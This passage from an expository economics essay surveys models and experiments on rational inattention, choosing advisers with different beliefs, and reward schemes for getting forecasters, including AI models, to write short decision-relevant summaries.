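| 0.604 | 90.9% | 74.4% |
| 0.5 | 90.0% | 70.0% |
| 0.2 | 68.9% | 30.0% |

An expert who starts with belief 0.7 that R is right concentrates on that case. At λ = 0.455, he chooses R 96% of the time when R is right, but chooses L only 75% of the time when L is right. The president would like him to catch more of the cases in which L is right, but he doesn't because it takes effort. A neutral expert is right 90% of the time in either case. He learns more but pays less attention to the case she thinks likely, so she does exactly as well with him as with the first expert. An expert who starts at 0.604 is best for her. He is right 94% of the time when R is right and 84% of the time when L is right.

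Ilinov and colleagues show that the best expert's odds are the square root of the principal's. The president's odds on R are 0.7/0.3 = 2.33, so the best expert's are 1.53, which corresponds to a probability of 0.604. The rule does not depend on λ. With more than two options, it applies to the odds between any two of them, and the best expert considers at least as many options as one who agrees with the principal. In the hiring example, the odds that an outsider is good are one to nine, so the best manager believes the odds are one to three, or that one outsider in four is good. He makes the same hires as a manager with the right belief and a 9% quota.

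In the abstract of a 2025 revision, Ilinov and colleagues describe the underlying problem as confirmatory learning, in which the expert's choice of what to learn favours the action that looked best at the start. A more uncertain expert does this less.

The president's gain depends on her own belief being accurate. If the true probability that R is right is 0.9, the expert who started at 0.7 is right 94.3% of the time and the one who started at 0.604 is right 92.9% of the time. If the true probability is closer to 0.5 than she thinks, the lead of the more uncertain expert, who started at 0.604, grows. At 0.5, he is right 89.0% of the time and the expert who started at 0.7 is right 85.7% of the time.

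An expert who shares the principal's beliefs would do just as well if he had a suitable preference for one of the actions, or if she paid him extra for choosing it. No combination of these instruments does better than the best expert alone, and payments cost the principal money. Nor can she gain by paying the best expert for right decisions if a unit of pay costs her as much as it is worth to him. Banning actions helps the principal in Szalay's model and in the related model of Ball and Gao (2024), but never here, because each action is the only right one in some state and there is no compromise action to forbid. These results rely on payoffs that depend only on whether the decision was right. When some mistakes are worse than others, an expert with different preferences can be strictly better than any expert with different beliefs.

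The president can keep the final decision. If the expert only makes a recommendation, she will follow it because it is informative enough by her own standards.

*Essays in Strategic Information Provision* (Senkov 2023), which contains a later version of the model, gives two historical examples. Walter Heller, who chaired Lyndon Johnson's Council of Economic Advisers, helped design the War on Poverty but later urged the president to spend less. Ronald Reagan renominated Paul Volcker to head the Federal Reserve in 1983 after the two clashed over policy. Volcker fits the model better, since Johnson inherited Heller from Kennedy. Neither case shows that the president chose an adviser because of his doubts, and Reagan may simply have wanted to reassure financial markets.

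### Paying for a short summary

Unlike these principals, who all leave the learning to someone else, the decision maker in *Decision-Relevant Predictions* (Hudson, Sosis and Petrov, 2026) does her own reading and wants to do less of it. She depends on a forecaster, possibly an AI system, who knows more than she does, cares only about his reward, and chooses what goes into the summary she reads. She chooses how to reward him, and wants the summary to be as short as possible without leaving out anything that matters to her decision.

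In Lipnowski and colleagues' model, the principal shortens material so that the agent learns more than he otherwise would. Hudson and colleagues want to save the reader effort without changing her decision. They take her way of deciding as given, and a simpler summary can at best lead her to the decision she would make with more detail.

In their example, a firm can keep its old software or deploy a new version. The result may exceed the target (worth 10), meet it (9), or be a minor (5) or major (0) failure. With the old software, these outcomes have probabilities 0.05, 0.65, 0.25 and 0.05; with the new version, 0.45, 0.30, 0.05 and 0.20. A summary can merge outcomes, and the decision maker then treats the merged ones as equally likely. If the two options look equally good, she keeps the old software.

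| Outcomes in the summary | Old software | New version | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 7.60 | 7.45 | Keep |
| Success, minor failure, major failure | 7.90 | 7.38 | Keep |
| Success, failure | 7.40 | 7.75 | Deploy |
| None distinguished | 6.00 | 6.00 | Keep |

There are two reasonable definitions of the best summary. One is the simplest summary that no further detail would overturn, which here distinguishes three outcomes. The other is the simplest summary that leads to the same decision as full information, which here is an empty summary because the decision maker's default happens to be the right choice. An empty summary would be of little use to a decision maker who wants to understand her decision or defend it to someone else.

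Paying a forecaster by a proper scoring rule, such as one based on the squared error of the forecast, makes honest probabilities his best report. But the rule takes the list of outcomes as given. Hudson and colleagues prove that no scoring rule for a single forecaster always gets him to choose the right list, under either definition.

The proof considers the summary that distinguishes no outcomes, which gives probability 1 to "something will happen" whatever the forecaster knows. This summary is the same whether it omits a vital fact or there is nothing more to report. If the rule gives it the highest score, the forecaster will always submit it, even when it leads to the wrong decision. If some other summary scores higher, he will never submit the uninformative one, even when it is the right one. Waiting for the outcome does not help, because the decision maker observes only the outcome of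 the option she took. If she deploys the new version of the software, she will not find out how the old one would have done.

### Second opinions and rebuttals

Two forecasters who know the same things can solve the problem. In the second-opinion scheme, a writer submits a summary, and a checker either repeats it or adds detail. Let S be a score between 0 and 1 that is higher for simpler summaries. The writer's reward is 2S(writer) − S(checker), and the checker's reward is the negative of that. If the added detail changes the decision, the writer also loses 4 points to the checker, which is more than either can gain or lose through simplicity.

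Suppose that S is 1 for a summary that distinguishes nothing, 2/3 for two outcomes, 1/3 for three and 0 for four.

| Writer's summary | Checker's best reply | Writer's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing distinguished | Distinguish success from failure, so the decision becomes "deploy" | −2.67 |
| Success, failure | Split failure into minor and major, so the decision becomes "keep" | −3.00 |
| Success, minor failure, major failure | Repeat | 0.33 |
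| All four | Repeat | 0 |

The writer does best with three outcomes. Hudson and colleagues prove that in equilibrium the writer always submits a simplest summary that no further detail would overturn, and the checker repeats it. The decision maker never has to look at the full forecast, because the checker would have profited from any important omission.

In the first row, the checker earns his reward by adding a detail that leads to the wrong decision, because the scheme rewards him for changing her mind in either direction. The rebuttal scheme corrects this by letting the writer answer with more detail. If that changes the decision back, the checker pays a penalty instead of collecting one. A checker who split a blank summary into success and failure would then lose, because the writer could split failure into minor and major and restore the decision to keep the old software. The writer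 therefore pays no penalty for the blank summary, and the decision is the same as it would have been with full information.

Both schemes treat information as important if it would change this decision maker's mind. If she misreads detailed forecasts, the rebuttal scheme leads her to the same decision she would have reached by misreading all of the detail. The guarantees also assume that the forecasters have the same information, know how she decides and do not collude. Making the rewards add up to zero removes the motive to collude within a single decision, but two human experts who expected to work together often might still agree not to challenge each other. Hudson and colleagues see an advantage in AI systems without memory, because one system can play both roles without being able to collude with itself. They adapt the schemes to train such a system, which repeatedly receives the previous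 summary and replaces it, and extend them to cases in which the forecasters must also supply the probabilities.

### Trials with images and computer code

Hudson and colleagues tested the second-opinion reward on MNIST, a standard set of 784-pixel images of handwritten digits. They trained one model, the judge, to recognise digits from partly hidden images. A second model saw the whole image and chose which pixels to show the judge. Its reward depended on how few pixels it revealed and on whether adding pixels to a selection substantially changed the judge's answer.

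After 400 training steps, the second model revealed an average of 34.9 pixels on images it had not seen in training, and the judge identified more than 98.5% of the digits. A version that revealed two digits at once needed 54.3 pixels, with similar accuracy. In one run, the model learned to show more pixels, then fewer, and briefly showed so few that the judge made mistakes. The reward for changing the judge's answer then led it to restore the important pixels. The experiment shows that one can train a model with this reward, but the judge's decision here is simple, and anyone can check whether it was right.

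The other experiments are closer to practical use. A model sees a programming problem and two solutions, and proposes tests to help a judge choose the better one. The solutions come from a set of 164 short Python problems and include 1,189 correct programs and 2,507 with bugs, all of which pass at least half of the existing tests.

In the first of these experiments, Claude Opus 5 proposed the tests and the weaker Claude Sonnet 5 judged the solutions from the tests alone, without seeing the code. When the prompt just asked for tests, Opus 5 supplied nearly 14 on average. Prompts that insisted on brevity and relevance reduced this to just under 2, but the judge then chose less accurately. Prompts that described one of the two schemes and told Opus 5 to maximise its reward led to fewer tests and more accurate judgments than the ordinary prompts. But Hudson and colleagues ran only the first turn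 of each scheme, so no checker replied. The result shows that the schemes are a good way to explain to a capable model what a useful summary is, but not that the rewards themselves keep the model honest. Hudson and colleagues also acknowledge that a better ordinary prompt might work as well.

They did apply the rewards in training eight smaller open models, with each model also serving as its own judge. The number of tests fell for six models, four of them by a large amount. It rose slightly for one and sharply for the smallest, Granite 4.2 3B, which seems to have been too weak to learn the task. The judge's accuracy barely changed for seven models but dropped significantly for Nemotron 3 30B-A3B, one of the four that cut their tests the most.

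## What experiments show, and what choices reveal about welfare

Hudson and colleagues used AI models as readers, but the judge, the student and the boss are people. The case for withholding information from them assumes that people read more carefully when more is at stake and change what they read when the available material changes. Economists have tested both assumptions.

### Counting dots for a reward

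Dewan and Neligh (2019), in *Estimating Information Cost Functions in Models of Rational Inattention*, asked 81 people at Columbia University to count dots. Each screen showed 38 to 42 dots, with each number equally likely, and subjects could look for as long as they wanted. Before the dots appeared, the screen displayed a reward between 1 and 100. Each subject saw every reward once. A correct answer in a randomly chosen task gave the subject a percentage chance, equal to that task's reward, of winning a prize of $10 or $20.

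If a subject is rationally inattentive, his accuracy never falls when the reward rises, and the answer he gives is at least as likely to be right as any other. Dewan and Neligh could not reject these conditions for 70 of the 81 subjects. Only 42 of the 70 clearly did better at higher rewards. Some of the others may have responded too weakly to detect from 100 right-or-wrong answers.

To find out what attention costs these 42 people, Dewan and Neligh compared nine models of how accuracy responds to the reward. With a mutual-information cost and five possible answers, for example, accuracy at reward r is

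P = e^(r/λ) / (4 + e^(r/λ)).

At λ = 30 this is 26% for a reward of 10, 57% for a reward of 50 and 88% for a reward of 100. Four of the nine models were the best fit for at least one subject.

| Attention cost | How accuracy responds to the reward | Subjects it fits best |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual information | Logistic curve, as above | 19 |
| Tsallis entropy, a generalisation of mutual information | Curve of flexible shape | 7 |
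| Fixed cost of looking closely | One sudden jump | 10 |
| Cost of a more precise, normally distributed signal | Rises ever more slowly | 6 |

The first two costs are posterior-separable, so the theorem that full disclosure is always best with two states applies to 26 of the 42. It does not cover people with a fixed cost. In an illustration by Dewan and Neligh, a glance at the dots gives an accuracy of 30%, and a close look costs 30 and raises accuracy to 80%. A person with this cost looks closely when the reward is above 60. If someone rearranged the dots so that a glance gave no clue, the person could only guess, with 20% accuracy, or look closely, and would look closely at any reward above 50. For rewards between 50 and 60, making the glance useless would therefore raise accuracy from 30% to 80%.

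The data do not clearly distinguish the models. A sudden jump often fits nearly as well as a logistic curve, and Dewan and Neligh could not rule out a jump for 29 of the 42 subjects. Both entropy-based costs imply that a subject gives each of the four wrong answers equally often, but they found that subjects generally did not. The exam example similarly assumes that any two answers are equally hard to tell apart.

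Other evidence goes against posterior separability itself. Dasaratha and He (2026) report in *Attention and Social Learning* that Denti (2022) showed that subjects in a similar experiment by Dean and Neligh violated conditions that every posterior-separable cost implies. Dasaratha and He also measured how strongly attention responds to money. They showed 600 people recruited online a grid of 225 orange and purple balls and asked which colour was in the majority. The split was always 115 to 110, so anyone who counted carefully could be sure. Raising the reward for a correct answer 25-fold, from $0.05 to $1.25, increased accuracy only from 63% to 69%, and people spent about 12 seconds longer on each grid.

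### Buyers who anticipate the seller

A principal who changes the available information relies on the agent to notice and adjust. Almog and Martin (2024), whose trading game Dasaratha and He discuss, tested whether buyers adjust their attention to a seller's strategy. In a Hamburg laboratory, 238 people played first as sellers and then as buyers. A product was worth 100 or 50 points to the buyer, with equal probability, and only the seller knew which. Products worth 100 always cost 50. For products worth 50, the seller chose how often to charge 50 instead of 25. The buyer saw the price and had two minutes to work out the value, if he wished, by adding up 20 numbers. If he declined to buy, he got 12.5 points.

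In one version the seller got nothing when the buyer declined, and in the other she got 20 points. Sellers in the second version therefore had more reason to overcharge, although the buyer's payoffs were the same in both.

| | Seller gets 0 if the buyer declines | Seller gets 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Poor products priced at 50 | 43.6% | 55.2% |
| Buyers' estimate of that share | 50.8% | 61.8% |
| Good products declined at a price of 50 | 23.4% | 17.8% |
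| Poor products bought at a price of 50 | 18.2% | 13.7% |
| Chance that a product was good when the buyer bought at 50 | 91.4% | 92.1% |
| Chance that it was good when he declined at 50 | 42.1% | 28.6% |

Buyers expected more overcharging, and they wrongly declined and wrongly bought products less often, so they seem to have paid more attention. The evidence for this is moderate, since only the fall in wrongly declined products is statistically significant. With controls for arithmetic skill, the overall mistake rate was 4.7 percentage points lower, but this is significant only at the 10% level after accounting for repeated decisions by the same person.

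The mutual-information cost predicts a change in the opposite direction. Under that cost, as in the judge example, an agent's prior does not affect the beliefs at which he stops learning. Buyers who expect more overcharging should therefore decline at the same belief as before, but more often, and so turn down more good products, whereas they actually turned down fewer. The results fit a model in which the cost of an investigation does not depend on the buyer's prior, as Gentzkow and Kamenica recommend for drug trials. A principal who uses mutual information to predict how a reader will respond to a change in his prior could get the direction wrong.

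### Does a second opinion crowd out attention?

The alibi crowded out the forensic evidence because the judge could learn the alibi without effort. Dasaratha and He looked for a similar effect with 393 further subjects. Each studied a grid and made an unpaid first guess at its majority colour. They then saw the guess of someone from the first group, who had looked at another grid with the same majority colour. Their final guess earned $0.50 if it was right. From the start, they knew both that they would see the other person's guess and how much that person had earned per correct answer.

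Suppose that the cost of attention is posterior-separable and treats both colours alike. If the judge with λ = 0.455 starts at 0.5 and reads for himself, he is right 90% of the time at an attention cost of 0.168, for a net payoff of 0.732. Now suppose that a colleague will give him an opinion afterwards. If the colleague is right more than 73.2% of the time, the judge should read nothing and follow the colleague. If the colleague is less accurate, he should read exactly as much as he would have alone and ignore the opinion. He should never combine the two, because information that does not settle his verdict is not worth its attention cost.

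The theory predicts that subjects will pay no more attention when they expect a better second opinion, and that those who have studied the grid will not change their minds when the other person disagrees.

| The other person earned | Time spent on the grid | Accuracy of first guess | Changed a guess that the other person contradicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.05 per correct answer | 25.9 seconds | 67.6% | 22.0% |
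| $1.25 per correct answer | 32.4 seconds | 68.4% | 27.7% |

Subjects who expected the better opinion spent more time on the grid, but their accuracy hardly differed from that of the others. Among those who spent at least ten seconds on it, about a fifth still switched when the other person disagreed. Both results go against the model.

One reason may be that subjects did not realise how much pay affects accuracy. Only 55% estimated that the better-paid people had been more accurate. But those who did realise it also failed to cut back. Dasaratha and He suggest that it is easier to weigh an opinion once it has arrived than to plan for it in advance. The design may also have increased effort, because subjects who expected an opinion from a well-paid person had themselves done two practice rounds at the high rate.

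The experiment is weaker evidence on whether outside information crowds out attention at all, because everyone in the second group received some. They paid about as much attention as the people in the first group who earned more for each right answer and had no one to rely on. But the groups are hard to compare, because the first did 20 rounds and sped up by about a second per round, while the second did only 12.

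It matters to a principal whether the agent has to plan. A judge who opens a file without alibis needs no foresight, because he is still uncertain and can see that only the forensic evidence will help. The student with the downplayed lesson has to work out in advance how much each distinction in the lesson will be worth to him, and many of Dasaratha and He's subjects could probably not do this.

### Has anyone tested withholding directly?

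The central prediction is that people who can choose how much to read sometimes decide better when they are given less to read. A search of laboratory research and of studies that show people simplified algorithmic predictions found no experiment that tests this. The closest studies vary something other than how much people are given to read.

*Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) reports a field experiment in admissions at a selective US college, with a sample of 19,545. Application readers saw a score from one of two algorithms that were about equally accurate overall but often disagreed about the same applicant. Their decisions hardly depended on which score they saw. Because the experiment did not vary the score's level of detail, it does not show whether a coarser score, or none, would have made readers study the rest of the application more closely. The result suggests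 that simplifying a score would change little where experts give it little weight.

In another study, writers left out information, though not to improve anyone's decisions. For *The Attention–Information Tradeoff*, Serra-Garcia (2025) hired freelance professionals to summarize scientific findings and paid some of them for attracting attention. They wrote nearly 600 summaries, according to UC San Diego's *Missing Information Can Misinform*, and more than 3,700 other people then took tests on what they had learned. One of the findings to be summarized was that a compound in broccoli slowed the growth of cancer cells in mice, and a summary that omits "in mice" gives a very different impression.

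The writers paid for attention passed on significantly less information, but did not make more factual errors. Their summaries made people want to know more, and interested readers ended up better informed. Most readers did not look further, and they ended up knowing less and holding more biased beliefs. Similarly, leaving out the alibis helps only if the judge then reads the forensic evidence.

The exam example could be run as a direct test. Two groups would answer the same questions with "true", "false" or "uncertain" and earn money for their marks. One group would get the complete lesson, and the other an edited lesson that reports every uncertain answer as true. In the model, the edited lesson gives better marks at any κ between 1/2 and 3/2, so it should work for a wide range of people. Students who get it should score higher and put in more effort, but if asked beforehand, they should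 choose the complete lesson. If the only possible answers were "true" and "false", the edited lesson should never raise marks, which would help to rule out other reasons why a shorter lesson might work.

### One set of verdicts, two judges

Even a successful test would leave the welfare question open, because the same verdicts can come with different net payoffs. A judge who convicts 75% of guilty defendants and under 4% of innocent ones could have reached those verdicts in two ways. If he received the digest with posteriors 0.1 and 0.9 and absorbed it without effort, his net payoff is 0.900. If he had the full file and stopped reading when it was no longer worth the effort, his net payoff is 0.770.

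Denti and Ravid (2023), in *Robust Predictions in Games with Rational Inattention*, prove a general version for any number of people who choose information and then act. They assume only that learning nothing is free, that more informative signals cost strictly more, and that people can choose any kind of signal. A person's payoff net of attention cost can then lie anywhere between what he would get if he learned nothing and what he would get if the same information were free. For the judge, this range is 0.700 to 0.900, so his verdicts show only that his attention cost is below 0.2.

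Some behaviour rules out costly attention, such as that of the prosecutor's judge, who convicts on a report that leaves him indifferent between convicting and acquitting. But if the report raised his belief in guilt to 0.51, he would convict 59% of defendants instead of 60%, and his reading it would be consistent with an attention cost below 0.012. Denti and Ravid show that, except in games with special payoffs such as auctions, any behaviour that could arise with free information could also arise, almost exactly, with costly information.

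Ignoring the judge's effort can reverse the welfare conclusion. Removing the alibis made more of his verdicts just, so someone who assumed that he receives information without effort would conclude that it made him better off by 0.1. When his effort is counted, it made him worse off by 0.1.

Denti and Ravid give an example from financial policy in which several investors decide whether to attack a distressed institution. A planner wants to maximise the investors' total payoff but does not know where their information comes from, so she judges each policy by its worst case. She may choose to strengthen the institution if she believes the investors were given their information, but she should never do so if she believes they acquired it at a cost.

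### Learning the cost before choosing the policy

A principal who wants to withhold information needs to know the agent's attention cost, but may learn little about it from the agent's behaviour under full disclosure. With the full file, the judge ignores the forensic evidence whether the cost of reading it is 0.2 or 0.4, yet removing the alibis helps at 0.2 and does harm at 0.4. Similarly, the student gives the same responses to the complete lesson for every κ between 1/2 and 2. Within that range, the teacher's best lesson might downplay some answers or exaggerate others, and she can't tell which from his past responses.

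She can learn more by varying the stakes. If the marks count m times as much, the student behaves as if his attention cost were κ/m. He starts to learn the complete lesson when κ/m falls to 1/2, which happens at m = 2κ. A student who needs the marks to count 1.6 times as much therefore has a κ of 0.8.

Dewan and Neligh's method works in the same way. When a subject chooses his accuracy to maximise his expected reward minus his attention cost, the reward equals the marginal cost of accuracy. Suppose he is right 20% of the time with no reward, and his accuracy rises linearly to 70% as the reward rises to 40. His attention cost at that point is the area of a triangle with base 0.5 and height 40, which is 10. His expected reward is 0.7 × 40 = 28, so his net payoff is 18. If he had received the same information without having to pay attention, his net payoff would have been 28.

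This calculation requires a smooth cost that rises faster and faster with accuracy, and Dewan and Neligh found clear evidence of that for only 13 of the 42 subjects who responded to rewards. The result also applies only to counting dots, so a teacher would need to repeat the exercise with lessons. If people misjudge their own attention costs, as the experiments by Bronchetti et al. suggest, she would recover the cost the student acts on, which may differ from the cost he bears.

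The observer must also know what the agent wants. In Almog and Martin's game, buying at a price of 50 yields 50 points if the product is good and nothing if it is poor, so a buyer who cares only about points should buy whenever the chance of a good product exceeds 25%. In both versions, the average chance at which buyers declined was above 25%. Almog and Martin explain this by a dislike of accepting unfair offers, and set the value of buying an overpriced product at −50 points, but their data are consistent with any value from about −21 to −290. The choice of value changes the estimate of how much the buyers gained from paying attention.

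### Fewer messages without any cost of attention

An agent might do better with less information even without attention costs. Sood and Best (2025), in *Frequentist Persuasion*, study an agent who takes in every message without effort but does not know what the messages mean. He has only a record of past messages and the true state in each case, and he estimates what a message means from how often each state occurred with it. If a message is not in his record, he does what would be best without any information. Sood and Best find that even a principal who shares his preferences exactly may then merge several states into one message.

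Suppose a new machine operator has to learn what some warning lights mean from a log of the last ten shifts. On a given shift, the machine runs normally with probability 0.60, has a pump fault with probability 0.35, or has a valve leak with probability 0.05. The right response is worth 1. Treating a leak as a pump fault, or the reverse, is worth 0.8, and any other mistake is worth 0.

If each state has its own light, there is a 60% chance that the leak light does not appear in the log. The operator then does not know what it means and keeps the machine running, which is the best choice given what he knew at the start. If leaks and pump faults share a light, he has almost certainly seen it, and he nearly always treats it as a pump fault.

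| Shifts in the log | Average payoff, separate lights | Average payoff, shared light |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.965 | 0.986 |
| 100 | 0.9997 | 0.990 |

The shared light is better until the log covers a little over 30 shifts. Sood and Best prove that as the log grows, the outcome approaches that of ordinary persuasion, in which a principal who shares the agent's aims has no reason to merge anything.

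A short record can also protect an agent from a principal with other aims. If the prosecutor's reports leave the true probability of guilt at exactly 0.5, a judge who estimates it from a long record underestimates it about half of the time and acquits. The prosecutor therefore exaggerates less than she would if he knew her reporting rule. As the record grows, his estimates become more reliable and she can move back towards incriminating three in seven innocent defendants, so the judge does best with a record of limited length. Wei's buyer similarly benefits from being somewhat inattentive, because the seller has to offer him something more useful.

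Sood and Best's explanation is theoretical, like the one based on attention costs, but the two have different implications for the agent. The operator benefits from the shared light without working harder, so he would choose it himself, and the objection to paternalism does not arise. The student who gets the edited lesson works harder and would have preferred the complete one.

An experiment could also distinguish inattention from inexperience. Higher stakes make an inattentive student read more, which reduces what the teacher can gain by withholding information, but they don't help an operator who has never seen the leak light. A longer log or a label under each light would help him. If people still did better with a shared light after reading the labels, inexperience could not be the reason.
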